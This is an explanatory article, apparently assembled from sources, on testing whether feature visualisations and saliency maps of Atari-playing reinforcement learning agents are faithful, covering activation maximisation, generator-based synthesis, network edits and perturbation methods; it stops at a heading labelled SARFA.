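# How to judge whether visualisations of Atari agents' features are meaningful when no ground truth exists

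## What Atari agents see and what a picture of their features claims

Feature visualisation means making pictures that show what a neural network responds to or relies on. Some researchers use the term only for synthesised images, but in its broad sense it covers any picture offered as evidence of what a network represents. Much of the early work studied networks that label photographs. Researchers later applied the same techniques to reinforcement learning agents, which are programs that learn to act by trial and error. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers on explaining such agents. Agents that play Atari 2600 games became a common test case for such visualisations.

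Nobody has an independent record of what an agent's network represents, so researchers have to test pictures of its features indirectly. Each test relies on some substitute for that record.

### The games and the network

The Atari 2600 is a home console from 1977. It has 128 bytes of working memory, a screen of 160 by 210 pixels in 128 colours, and a joystick whose positions and single button give 18 possible inputs. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) put an emulator of the console behind a common interface, so that one learning program could play dozens of games. The program sends a joystick action and gets back a screen and a reward, usually the change in score. In Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks, and scores points for each brick the ball knocks out. The interface also lets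 researchers read the console's memory and save and restore a game at any instant.

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network they called a deep Q-network (DQN) to play seven of these games from pixels alone. Their software turns each colour frame grey, shrinks it and crops it to 84 by 84 pixels. The network receives the four most recent frames together, because a single frame of Breakout shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. The agent cannot see the emulator's memory.

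The network is convolutional: its early layers slide small filters, each a grid of learned weights, across the image and compute at every position how strongly the filter responds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 text, prints the usual layout as code (*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) 

calls it an "Atari-style Q-network"). The first layer has 32 filters of 8 by 8 pixels, the second 64 filters of 4 by 4, and the third 64 filters of 3 by 3. A layer of 512 units then combines the results and feeds the outputs. Since each layer reads the one before it, a unit in the third layer depends on a patch of the frame 36 pixels square, a little under a fifth of the whole.

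A feature is a unit, channel or direction in the network's activations that responds to some pattern in the input. A unit is one number computed at one place, a channel is the whole grid of numbers that one filter produces, and a direction is a weighted mixture of units. Training adjusts the network's weights to predict and increase reward, and features that help with this may form without anyone designing them.

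An agent's outputs depend on its type. A value-based agent such as DQN has one output per action, the Q-value, which estimates the future reward from taking that action in the current state, with later rewards counting for less. The agent normally takes the action with the highest Q-value. An actor-critic agent has a policy, which gives a probability for each action, and a separate estimate of the state's value. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) studied actor-critic agents that receive one grey frame at a time and keep a memory of earlier ones.

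A Q-value combines the value of being in a state with the value of taking a particular action there. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) separates the two using the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) is the value of state s. For an agent that always takes its best action, V(s) is the highest Q-value in that state. The invented numbers below are for one Breakout frame, first intact, then with the score display painted over, then with the ball painted over.

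| Action | Q, intact | Advantage, intact | Q, no score | Advantage, no score | Q, no ball | Advantage, no ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 15.06 | 0 | 12.06 | 0 | 15.01 | −0.02 |
| Stay | 15.02 | −0.04 | 12.02 | −0.04 | 15.03 | 0 |
| Right | 15.00 | −0.06 | 12.00 | −0.06 | 15.02 | −0.01 |

Painting over the score lowers every Q-value by a fifth without changing the agent's move, while painting over the ball barely changes the Q-values but makes the agent stay where it is. A heatmap built from Q-values would therefore mark the score, and one built from advantages would mark the ball. These proportions are realistic. On Seaquest, a submarine game, Wang and colleagues report an average state value of about 15 and an average gap of about 0.04 between the values of the best two actions.

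### Three kinds of picture

Suppose a researcher suspects that one channel in the third layer of a Breakout agent responds to the ball. She could synthesise an image by adjusting the pixels of an artificial input step by step to raise the channel's activation. By showing the resulting image, she claims that its pattern is what excites the channel. If her suspicion is right, the image should contain small bright blobs. But the optimisation is unconstrained, so it may produce an image that could never appear in a game of Breakout.

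She could also collect real frames. Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2018), in *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, let an agent play, recorded a filter's response to every frame, sorted the frames by the strongest response and cut out the patch that caused it. These patches support a narrower claim, that they activated the filter most among the frames this agent saw. In Seaquest, the researchers had already noticed in videos of the network's activations that a third-layer unit seemed to respond to submarines, and its top patches did show submarines. This is decent support, although both methods use the same activations from the same game. A patch 36 pixels wide also holds more than one object. If the Breakout patches all show a ball close to bricks, we cannot tell from them whether the filter detects balls in general or only balls near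 bricks.

A saliency map is a heatmap over one game frame that scores how much each region matters to the agent's output. Some methods compute the scores from gradients, and others alter parts of the frame and measure how the output changes. Anyone who presents the map is claiming that the agent's output for that frame depends on the bright regions. For a trained Breakout agent, Greydanus and colleagues found that the policy's map highlighted the ball and paddle, while the value estimate's map highlighted the upper left of the wall. They took this as a sign that the agent had learned that digging a tunnel there was worthwhile. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes earlier uses of such maps on agents as mainly exploratory.

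The viewer supplies the words "ball" and "tunnel". A bright patch over the ball is evidence, at most, that those pixels affect the output, and concluding that the agent tracks the ball requires a further inference. So the viewer can be wrong about the network either because the picture is inaccurate or because they misread an accurate one.

### What is missing

Ground truth here would be an independent record of what the network represents. The game's state has a comparable record, since the console's 1,024 bits of memory hold it and a researcher can look up the ball's position at any frame. Researchers can also read every weight and activation in the network, but they have no record of what those numbers represent. Knowing that the ball is at column 40 does not settle whether any feature encodes the column, or whether the agent's next move depends on it.

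In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) rebuilt the console as two programs that match a reference emulator in every byte of memory and every pixel on 64 games, and that also let researchers compute gradients through the machine. Because they know how the console works, they can tell when a visualisation of it is wrong. In Space Invaders, the joystick moves the player's cannon, but the plain gradient of the screen with respect to the joystick was zero everywhere, which wrongly suggests that the joystick does nothing. The gradient was zero because the cannon's position is a whole-number index, and no gradient passes through it. When they replaced the index with a smooth interpolation, the gradient for a push to the right fell entirely on the cannon. Maier and colleagues did not study a trained agent, so this checks only explanations of the console, and they state that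 their system is not yet a benchmark for explanation methods.

### Faithful, plausible, useful

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) warns against accepting explanations of language software because they look right. This mistake is also easy to make with pictures of an Atari agent's features, since there is no ground truth to check them against, and the paper's distinctions apply here too. Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the network actually computes. Plausibility is how convincing people find it, which for an Atari agent largely means how well it matches what they expect the agent to use. Usefulness is whether it helps people do some task better.

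Imagine a program that finds the ball in each Breakout frame by its colour and paints a glow around it, without using any information from the agent. Its maps would be highly plausible but wholly unfaithful, and they would look the same for a strong agent and for one with random weights. A map can also be faithful but implausible. As the ball approached a strong Pong agent, nearly all the weight in Greydanus and colleagues' map was on the agent's own paddle and almost none was on the ball. They explain that the ball and the opponent move deterministically, so the agent needs little information about them from each frame. The map is faithful if they are right, and its oddness alone is no evidence against it.

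As an example of an explanation that is useful but not faithful, Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heatmap over text that highlights random content words when the system's answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with the nicer-looking maps and would make better decisions, but they would learn nothing true about how the system works. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement of an explanation's quality should not be used to measure faithfulness, because people who could judge faithfulness would already understand the model. They also want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies and will fail somewhere. The same difficulty arises outside games, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, in which different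 proxies rest on different assumptions.

### Why agents are harder to check than classifiers

When a photograph is labelled "robin", a researcher can check whether the heatmap falls on the bird, although this tests only whether the heatmap is plausible. A Breakout frame does not allow even this check, because it has no label for the correct move. The agent learns from the score, and Mnih and colleagues point out that the reward for an action may arrive thousands of steps later. The reason for a move may therefore lie in something that the current frame does not show. Huber, Limmer and André (2021) stress this difficulty in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*.

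A Q-value combines the value of a state, meaning how good it is to be there, with the advantage of an action, meaning how it compares with the other actions available. Wang and colleagues' network computes the two in separate streams, so they could map each one for the racing game Enduro. The value map highlighted the road, the horizon where new cars appear, and the score. The advantage map showed little until a car was directly ahead. An ordinary DQN outputs only the combined number, so a researcher has to decide which part a map is supposed to explain before testing it. Huber and colleagues use the advantage for the choice of action and the Q-value for how good the state is.

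Researchers have found five substitutes for the missing ground truth. First, they can replace the agent's learned weights with random ones. If the map stays the same, it cannot reflect what the agent learned. Second, they can hide or restore the pixels that a map ranks highest, which should change the agent's output more than doing the same to other pixels. Third, they can edit the game's state to move an object, have the game redraw the frame, and see whether the agent reacts as their reading of the picture predicts. Fourth, they can plant a fault, for example by training an agent to use a shortcut, so that they know part of the right answer beforehand. Fifth, they can test whether the pictures help people with a task, such as telling a sound agent from a flawed one, but this is evidence of usefulness and only indirectly of faithfulness.

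## Images synthesised to excite the agent's network

Activation maximisation is the usual way to synthesise an image for a chosen feature. Erhan and colleagues introduced it in 2009 for networks that recognise images. Because a synthesised image does not start from a particular game frame, as a saliency map does, researchers hope it will show what the feature responds to in general.

### Gradient ascent on the input

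Training changes a network's weights so that its outputs improve. Activation maximisation leaves the weights alone and changes the input. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) the goal is

x* = arg max f(x)

where f(x) is the activation of the chosen unit or channel for an input x, and x* is the input that makes this activation highest. No formula gives x* for a deep network, so a program climbs towards it in small steps. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) describes the procedure for image networks. For a DQN agent it runs as follows.

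1. Fix the trained weights and choose a unit.
2. Fill an input of the right shape with random noise. For DQN's stack of four frames this means 28,224 numbers.
3. Run the input through the network and read the unit's activation.
4. Compute the gradient ∂f/∂x, which gives, for each pixel, how fast the activation would rise if that pixel became brighter.
5. Move every pixel a little in that direction: x ← x + η ∂f/∂x, where η is the step size.
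6. Repeat from step 3 for a fixed number of rounds.

The optimisation usually ends at a local maximum, an input that no small change improves, and different starting noise can produce a different image.

A first-layer filter is an easy case because it computes a weighted sum of pixels. While it is active, the gradient is the filter's own weights, so each step adds a faint copy of them to the image. In deeper layers the gradient changes from step to step, and the optimisation can move anywhere in the space of possible inputs. Nearly all of that space is noise that no game would display, and training gave the network no reason to respond sensibly to it. The result is often a fooling example, an input that excites the unit strongly but doesn't look like anything recognisable.

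Regularisers are the standard defence against unnatural images. Some are penalties, so the program maximises f(x) − λR(x), where R(x) is large for unnatural images and λ sets the penalty's weight. Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so penalising it favours smooth images. An L1 penalty adds up the pixels' absolute values and drives pixels to zero if they contribute nothing to f(x). Other regularisers act between steps. The program blurs the image, or shifts, rotates, rescales or crops it at random, so that only patterns that withstand these changes become stronger.

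Researchers developed these regularisation methods for photographs, and some suit Atari badly. Total variation penalises isolated bright dots, such as the ball in Pong. Random rotation favours patterns that still excite the unit when tilted, although Pong's paddles never tilt.

### What the method produced on Atari agents

Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, applied activation maximisation to a DQN agent and got images far from any valid game frame. They tried total variation, Gaussian blurring, random shifts, rotations, scaling and cropping, and a more elaborate update rule that Rupprecht had helped develop, but none of these produced images close to a valid frame. They think the features such an agent learns are too simple to reconstruct a frame from. This is plausible, since a Pong agent can play well by locating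 two paddles and a ball. Their evidence is a set of images for readers to compare by eye.

Such and colleagues had obtained somewhat better images a few months earlier. They synthesised inputs for DQN and for Rainbow, a stronger relative of DQN that predicts a probability for each level of future reward instead of a single Q-value. For one Rainbow output on Seaquest, the image seemed to contain submarines and the seabed. They could not interpret the images for DQN's Q-values, which is consistent with Rupprecht and colleagues' results. In Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, one Rainbow unit's image had stripes like lanes. The Pong images had vertical lines and small blobs. Such and colleagues called these images evocative but said they needed further checks.

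These results are slightly weaker because the regularisers for the third-layer images were tuned by hand to improve image quality. Tuning this way selects for images that look plausible, so the final images partly reflect the taste of the person who tuned them.

They also compared some synthesised images with the real patches that excited the same unit. One Rainbow unit's image contained objects that blink between frames, and its top patches showed the submarine blinking just before it ran out of oxygen, so the two methods support each other. Another unit's image was unreadable, so its interpretation rests entirely on its patches, which showed the submarine close to the surface of the water.

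### The Atari Model Zoo

These images come from the Atari Model Zoo, a collection of trained agents with software for inspecting them. It covers 55 games and seven learning algorithms. DQN, Rainbow and Ape-X learn the values of actions. A2C and IMPALA use gradients to adjust a policy directly. ES and Deep GA are evolutionary algorithms that try random changes to the weights and favour those that score well. All seven use the same three convolutional layers, so a researcher can compare the same layer across algorithms.

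For each algorithm they ran themselves, Such and colleagues trained at least three agents per game, starting from different random weights. They saved each agent before training, which can serve as a control, then after one, two, four, six and ten hours, after 400 million and one billion frames, and at human-level performance if the agent reached it. For DQN and Rainbow, they imported agents that others had trained, and only the final versions were available. Every saved agent comes with 2,500 steps of recorded play, including the frames, the console's memory and the network's activations.

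The comparisons revealed differences that scores alone would not. In the agents trained by gradients, first-layer filters put more weight on the newest of the four frames than on older ones, while the evolutionary agents showed no such preference. On Venture, where DQN and A2C often failed to learn, their filters looked close to random. The submarine unit mentioned earlier belonged to an Ape-X agent. Such and colleagues found no equivalent in the evolutionary agents, whose activity seemed spread over many units, so drawing one unit at a time would reveal little about them.

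Researchers can easily use the Zoo to check whether a picture changes with the algorithm, the training time or the random start, but it has no ground truth for judging whether a picture is correct. Such and colleagues called their synthesised images a first exploration, and suggested that a generative model of Atari frames might keep future images closer to the game.

### A generator trained on the game's frames

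Rupprecht and colleagues synthesised images to excite the agent's network using a generator based on a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that learn to compress images and restore them. The encoder turns a frame into a code made up of a mean and a spread for each of 100 numbers. The decoder draws a point from that distribution and turns it back into a frame. The space of codes is called the latent space. To train the generator, they recorded 10,000 frames while the agent played, with a one-in-ten chance of a random move at each step.

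An ordinary autoencoder tends to lose small objects. If a ball covers two of the 7,056 pixels in a frame, leaving it out costs almost nothing in average accuracy, though the agent cannot play without it. The researchers therefore trained the generator on a loss with three terms:

L(s) = L_p(s) + η L_a(s) + λ KL(f(s), N(0, I))

Here s is a frame, f(s) is now its code, η is 0.001 and λ is 0.0001.

- L_p is the reconstruction term. It measures the squared difference between the real and restored frames, and weights each pixel by the size of the gradient of the agent's output there. An error on the ball then costs more than an error in the background.
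- L_a is the agent term. It is the squared difference between the agent's outputs on the real frame and on the restored one.
- The KL term penalises codes whose distribution strays from a standard Gaussian. With the codes kept in this region, a random draw from the Gaussian should decode to something like a frame.

After this training, the program fixes the weights of the generator and the agent and searches the latent space. It starts from a random code, decodes it into a frame, feeds the frame to the agent and scores the agent's output with a target function T. It then adjusts the code by gradient descent to reduce E(x) = T + αR(x), where x is the code and R(x) again penalises distance from the Gaussian. Since the program changes only the code, it can produce only frames that the decoder can generate.

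The target function expresses what kind of situation the researcher wants to see.

| Target | Effect on the Q-values | Situation sought |
|---|---|---|
| Single action | Raises the Q-value of one action, such as "left" | That action is worth a lot |
| T+ | Raises the lowest Q-value | Every action is good |
| T− | Lowers the highest Q-value | There is no good way out |
| T± | Widens the gap between highest and lowest | One action is right and another is wrong |
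| S+ or S− | Raises or lowers the sum of all Q-values | A random move would turn out well or badly |

The researchers replace the highest Q-value with a smooth substitute, Σ qᵢ exp(βqᵢ) / Σ exp(βqᵢ), which approaches the true maximum as β grows. With invented Q-values of 1, 2 and 5 and β = 1, it gives 4.79. They ran the method on about 50 Atari games, and the images recognisably resemble the games. For example, on Kung Fu Master, T± produced an image of a fighter in poor health with enemies closing in from both sides.

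### Playing from reconstructed frames

Rupprecht and colleagues tested whether the generator preserves what the agent needs by having the agent play while it saw only reconstructions of the real frames. A perfect generator would leave the score unchanged. They averaged scores over 20 runs.

| What the agent saw | Pong | Atlantis | Q*bert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real frames | 14 | 108 | 64 |
| Plain autoencoder | −8 | 95 | 26 |
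| Weighted reconstruction only | 4 | 98 | 28 |
| Full method | 14 | 109 | 31 |

A Pong score is the agent's points minus its opponent's, so the agent went from winning comfortably to losing with the plain autoencoder. The full method restored its score completely. Pong is a demanding test because a blurred ball in a few frames can lose the agent a point. Atlantis is less informative, since even the plain autoencoder kept most of the score. On Q*bert, the full method recovered less than half of the original score, so its reconstructions evidently lack something the agent uses in that game.

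The test also measures only reconstructions of frames that occurred in play, whereas the published images come from searching the latent space for extreme values. A generator could reconstruct ordinary frames well and still produce nonsense in the regions the search reaches. The researchers did measure how new their images were, and in simulated driving scenes, 73% of the images differed from the closest training frame in more than a fifth of their pixels, but an impossible scene would also count as new by this measure.

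Saulières reproduces an example of such a scene from a related method by Olson and colleagues. That method also uses a generator, and it alters a frame just enough for the agent to choose a different action. In the Ms. Pac-Man example, the agent moves right in the original frame and would move left in the altered one, but Ms. Pac-Man is missing from the altered frame. The network still outputs an action for it, even though there is no character to move.

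### How much of the image comes from the agent

In their supplement, Rupprecht and colleagues mention that the generator produced reasonable images even for Montezuma's Revenge, where the DQN agent had learned no meaningful policy. They present this as a strength of the method, but it also means that a convincing image is no evidence that the agent has learned anything.

The agent's play supplies the training frames, its gradients weight the reconstruction, its outputs enter the loss, and its Q-values steer the search. But the decoder learns the walls, ladders and figures from the recorded frames, and will draw them whatever the Q-values are. We can therefore learn about the agent only from which of the possible frames the search selects. A fair test would train one generator on frames from a separate source, such as human play, and then run the same search for several agents, including an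 untrained network as a control. We could then attribute what the images share to the game and the generator, and their differences to the agents.

The main evidence for the method comes from Seaquest, in which the player's submarine has to surface for air before its oxygen runs out. When the researchers synthesised images to maximise the Q-value of each action in turn, many of the images showed a low oxygen meter for every action, not only for "up". They inferred that the agent had not learned the importance of surfacing. They then watched several games and found that it died mainly from suffocation, not from collisions with enemies.

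This has the right form for a test, because the pictures suggested a prediction that play could have refuted. But the generator might explain part of the result. An agent that regularly suffocates records many frames with a low oxygen meter, so random draws from the generator might show low meters just as often. Comparing the optimised images with random draws would settle this. The Q-values also pose a problem. Wang and colleagues found that on Seaquest the value of the state far outweighs the differences between actions, so raising the Q-value of "up" and raising that of "left" may lead to much the same states. If so, the similarity of the images across actions is weak evidence of how the agent values surfacing. The high values the agent gave to low-oxygen states are more informative.

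Watching the games also confirmed only what the agent does. A network can have a feature for low oxygen that the agent doesn't use because it never discovered during training that surfacing helps. Such and colleagues found a first-layer filter that responds to the blinking meter, although in a different agent. The flaw was not hard to find by other means either. Videos in the Zoo show the A2C and evolutionary agents all diving to the seabed on Seaquest and shooting fish until their oxygen runs out. Rupprecht and colleagues concede that one could spot the flaw in the 10,000 training frames, and claim only that a handful of images is much quicker to review.

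Their driving experiment raises the same doubt about the generator. They trained an agent in a simulator whose pedestrians never stepped in front of cars, then synthesised states to which it assigned low value. None of the images showed a car about to hit a person, which suggested that the agent had not learned to avoid pedestrians, and it did run people over when the researchers moved it to a simulator with distracted pedestrians. However, a generator trained on states from the first simulator would have seen few or no near-collisions, so it might have produced none even for an agent that assigned them low value.

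### Diversity and readable features

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, found the same failure in CoinRun, a platform game in which the player jumps past saws and enemies to reach a coin. A program generates a new layout for every level. Activation maximisation produced only "featureless clouds of color" beyond the network's first layer. They tried varying the random shifts, penalising extreme colours, changing the objective and retraining the agent on randomly drawn sprites, but none of these changes helped noticeably.

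Their explanation is that CoinRun requires little visual skill. An agent can recognise a saw by a small arrangement of pixels, and this shortcut works on the narrow range of images the game produces. Gradient ascent immediately produces images outside that range, where the shortcut responds unpredictably. The explanation would fit Atari games equally well.

Hilton and colleagues instead sampled a few thousand real frames from play, used a factorisation method to combine the channels of one layer into a small number of directions, and displayed the patches that excited each direction most. Many directions responded to a clear subject, such as coins, saws or the ends of platforms. One responded both to coins and to a white square in the corner of the screen that indicates full speed to the right, so labelling it only as a coin feature would have been incomplete.

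"Understanding RL Vision" reports readable features of this kind only in agents trained on many different levels. It therefore proposes the diversity hypothesis, that a network tends to develop interpretable features at a given level of abstraction if and only if its training data vary enough at that level. CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects but not their appearance or the rules of motion, and the readable features were in the layer that locates objects.

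To examine the idea, they trained agents on seven different numbers of levels, two agents for each number. Two researchers then judged eight features per agent without being told how many levels it had trained on. For each feature, the researchers judged whether it kept to the same kind of object and whether its effect on the agent's value estimate made sense. The table gives averages over the agents and, for the ratings, over the researchers too.

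| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features rated interpretable | Range of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% | 70–96% |

The trend is strong, but the individual ratings are unreliable. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other judged 8.75% interpretable. Hilton and colleagues add that the raters could partly guess the number of levels from the shape of the value estimates and stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. They call the hypothesis highly unproven.

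If the diversity hypothesis is right, Atari agents should have few readable features, because most of these games repeat the same scenes. The poor images would then be due partly to the agents and not only to the method. The Ape-X agent's submarine unit looks like a counterexample, though Seaquest varies the positions of submarines and so is arguably diverse at the level of objects. Counterexamples are too easy to explain away like this while nobody can measure diversity beforehand, a problem Hilton and colleagues list among their open questions.

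Their best evidence comes from editing the network. If a direction v detects saws, removing v from the activations should blind the agent to saws and change little else. They multiplied the next layer's weights by the matrix P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖², which deletes the component along v and keeps the rest. They edited one copy of the network for saws and another for enemies moving left, and ran each on 10,000 levels.

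| Version | Failed on saws | Failed on enemies moving left | Failed on enemies moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Saw direction removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Left-moving enemy direction removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |

Both edits did mainly what the labels predicted. Some extra failures on enemies moving right are unsurprising, since enemies can turn round. But the edits did not blind the agent completely. When the researchers made the saws invisible, the unedited agent failed on them in 32.2% of levels, well above the 12.76% that the edit caused, so the network must have other ways of detecting saws. The researchers had used the pictures to find a real feature, but not the whole mechanism. This check does not depend on whether a picture looks right, and researchers could apply it to a feature found through a synthesised image.

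### Images detached from normal behaviour

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, asked whether a synthesised image must be related to how a network handles ordinary input. They worked with networks that label photographs, and added a small circuit to one of them. The circuit included a classifier that distinguished photographs from images under synthesis with 99.49% accuracy. On photographs, the circuit made one unit copy the response of a unit for feathers. During synthesis, it connected that unit to a different one, so that the resulting image showed a doughnut. With a small change, the image could show the Mona Lisa instead. The network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With another technique, they made all 512 units of a layer produce nearly the same image without any loss of accuracy.

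Nobody is likely to sabotage an Atari agent in this way, so Geirhos and colleagues' experiment on an unmodified network is more relevant. If a synthesised cat shows how the network recognises cats, it should excite roughly the same units in each layer as a photograph of a cat. They measured this on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. Synthesised images scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network, and their scores rose only in the last third.

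A reviewer objected that the synthesised images might fail simply because they are unfamiliar to the network. Geirhos and colleagues recomputed the baselines with unfamiliar photographs, including a set whose classes the network had not learned. Except in the last few layers, two of these photographs from the same class still produced more similar activations than a synthesised image and a matching photograph did. Ordinary unfamiliarity therefore does not fully explain the result, although Geirhos and colleagues allow that synthesised images may be much stranger than any photograph.

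Geirhos and colleagues also proved that the inputs at which a function is highest and lowest do not, in general, determine its values elsewhere. A synthesised image of a ball touching the bricks would therefore not show whether a Breakout unit also responds to balls elsewhere, and real patches have the same limitation. The proof concerns the worst case, and Geirhos and colleagues accept that networks in practice may behave better, though their counterexamples are simple functions that training could plausibly produce. They recommend using synthesised images to form hypotheses but not to confirm them, and always together with real examples. Real examples can be manipulated too. Nanfack and colleagues (2024) altered a network to change which photographs excite a unit most.

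An image could pass the layer-by-layer check and still be misleading. If every cow in the training data stands on grass, a unit that detects grass might yield an image of a cow on grass, and this image would pass. The check would still be useful for Rupprecht and colleagues' generator, because its agent term compares only the agent's final outputs. A reconstructed frame could therefore produce the right Q-values through the wrong intermediate activations, which comparing real and reconstructed frames layer by layer would reveal.

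### Recent work on game agents

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 examine the features of game agents through real play instead of synthesised images. *Local Reinforcement Learning with Action-Conditioned Root Mean Squared Q-Functions* (2025) shows the 20 most active units of a Breakout agent whose network takes both the state and a candidate action as input. When the ball approached the left side of the bricks, these units responded more strongly to "move left" than to "move right", and the pattern reversed on the other side. *ReShap* (2026) condenses stacked frames of Ms. Pac-Man and Road Runner into 16 features and charts their values and the agent's action at ten moments of play. Simple models, such as decision trees, then use the 16 values to imitate the agent.

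Other researchers make the network itself easier to interpret, an approach that Geirhos and colleagues also favour. *Pay Attention to What and Where?* (2025) builds an interpretable feature extractor into two kinds of Atari agent, a Rainbow variant and an actor-critic with memory. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) trains a Pong agent on six numbers, the positions of the paddles and the position and velocity of the ball, while penalising unnecessary connections. The network kept a perfect score of 21 with 37 parameters, few enough for the researchers to locate a flaw in its policy that others had already reported. This may not work as well for agents that learn from pixels, which must first locate the ball in the image.

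*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) scores features instead of relying on a viewer's impression. The agent plays a puzzle game in which it selects shapes and buckets. The researchers train a sparse autoencoder on the agent's internal activations. This network re-expresses the activations as a list of features, only a few of which are active at once. For each feature, the researchers compute precision, which is the share of decisions with the feature active that involve a given concept, such as a particular shape. On Atari, the console's memory could supply the labels for a similar score. High precision would show that a feature and an object occur together, but testing whether the agent acts on the feature would still require an intervention, like the edit to the CoinRun network.

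## How saliency maps are computed for an agent

A saliency map starts from a frame the agent saw, so it avoids the search through unnatural inputs that spoils many synthesised images. To make one, a researcher chooses a number to read from the network, such as the Q-value of the agent's chosen action, and a way of altering the frame. The map shows how much the number changes when each part of the frame is altered. Researchers have made both choices differently, so their maps of the same frame can look quite different.

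### Gradient maps

The simplest method considers a tiny change to each pixel:

S(i, j) = |∂f/∂x_ij|

where x_ij is the pixel in row i and column j, and f is the chosen number. This is the same gradient as in activation maximisation, but the researcher computes it only once, for a real frame, and draws its size as a heatmap. The gradients of several outputs together form a matrix called the Jacobian, so researchers often call these pictures Jacobian maps. Wang and colleagues' maps of value and advantage in Enduro were of this kind. The method is fast, because one backward pass through the network scores every pixel.

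Gradient saliency maps are often noisy and hard to read. Greydanus and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the changes a gradient describes may not have any physical meaning. In Breakout, the ball moves from place to place, but the gradient measures how the agent's output would change if one of the ball's pixels became very slightly brighter.

Weitkamp, van der Pol and Akata (2019), in *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games*, adapted a gradient method called Grad-CAM, which works on the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. Let Lᵏ be the grid of activations in channel k, and hᵃ the network's score for action a before it becomes a probability. The method averages the gradient over the Z positions in each channel, then uses the averages to weight the channels:

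αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂hᵃ/∂Lᵏᵢⱼ

map = ELU(Σₖ αₖ Lᵏ)

The ELU function leaves positive values unchanged and compresses negative ones. The program then enlarges the result to the size of the frame, so the map is smooth but coarse.

The formula includes a particular action, but its maps do not always vary with the action. In BeamRider, a shooting game, the agent fires a torpedo by pressing "up". Weitkamp and colleagues' map highlighted the display of remaining torpedoes even in frames where the agent chose another action. Perhaps the display affects the scores of all the actions, in which case the map does little to explain why the agent preferred one of them.

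### Hiding part of the frame

Perturbation methods alter a region of the frame I to get a new frame I′, run the agent on both frames and compare the outputs. Since they use only the agent's inputs and outputs, they work on any agent.

Greydanus and colleagues blur one small region at a time. The altered frame is

I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

where A is a blurred copy of the whole frame, M is a soft round mask centred on pixel (i, j), and ⊙ multiplies the images pixel by pixel. The result is blurred at the centre of the mask and blends into the original further out. They chose blurring because a patch of constant colour can introduce edges that were not in the frame. A blurred ball is still there, but the agent can be less sure where. They score the policy and the value estimate V separately:

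S_policy(i, j) = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

S_value(i, j) = ½ (V(I) − V(I′))²

Here π is the list of raw scores, or logits, that the network turns into action probabilities. The double bars mean that the program squares the change in each score and adds up the squares. The program repeats this at every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 altered frames for each frame of 80 by 80 pixels, and enlarges the grid of results to make the map.

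The agents have a memory, but the method blurs only the newest frame. A low score for a spot therefore means the agent depends little on new information from it, though the agent may still depend on what earlier frames showed there.

Occlusion paints a square patch in one colour, usually black, and moves it across the frame. The score is the drop in the Q-value of the chosen action:

S = q(I) − q(I′)

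The formula in Huber and colleagues' appendix is 1 − q(I′), which gives the same map once the scores are rescaled. Unlike the blur score, this score can be positive or negative and does not include the other actions. Black is close to the background colour of most Atari games, so a black patch nearly deletes whatever it covers. On a bright background, it would add an object instead.

Object masking, which Iyer and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses the same subtraction but hides a whole object, such as a submarine, by painting it in the background colour. This makes the altered frame more likely to be one the game could display, and the map has one score per object. However, a program must first find the objects, and the map can't show that the agent relies on anything the program didn't find.

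RISE hides many regions at once. The program draws a coarse grid, switches each cell on with probability p, enlarges the grid into a smooth mask and multiplies the frame by it. It repeats this for N random masks and computes for each pixel λ

S(λ) = (1 / pN) Σᵢ q(I ⊙ Mᵢ) Mᵢ(λ)

A pixel's saliency is roughly the average Q-value over the masks that left it visible. Huber and colleagues searched for good settings and then used 1,000 masks of 8 by 8 cells with p = 0.5.

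LIME first divides the frame into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. The program blacks out random combinations of them, records the agent's output each time, and fits a simple model to the results, usually a weighted sum:

q(I′) ≈ w₀ + Σₖ wₖ zₖ

where zₖ is 1 if superpixel k is visible and 0 if not. The fit gives more weight to altered frames that are close to the original, and the coefficient wₖ becomes the score of every pixel in superpixel k. The map depends heavily on the first step. If the segmentation merges a small ball with the background around it, LIME cannot score the ball by itself.

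### SARFA

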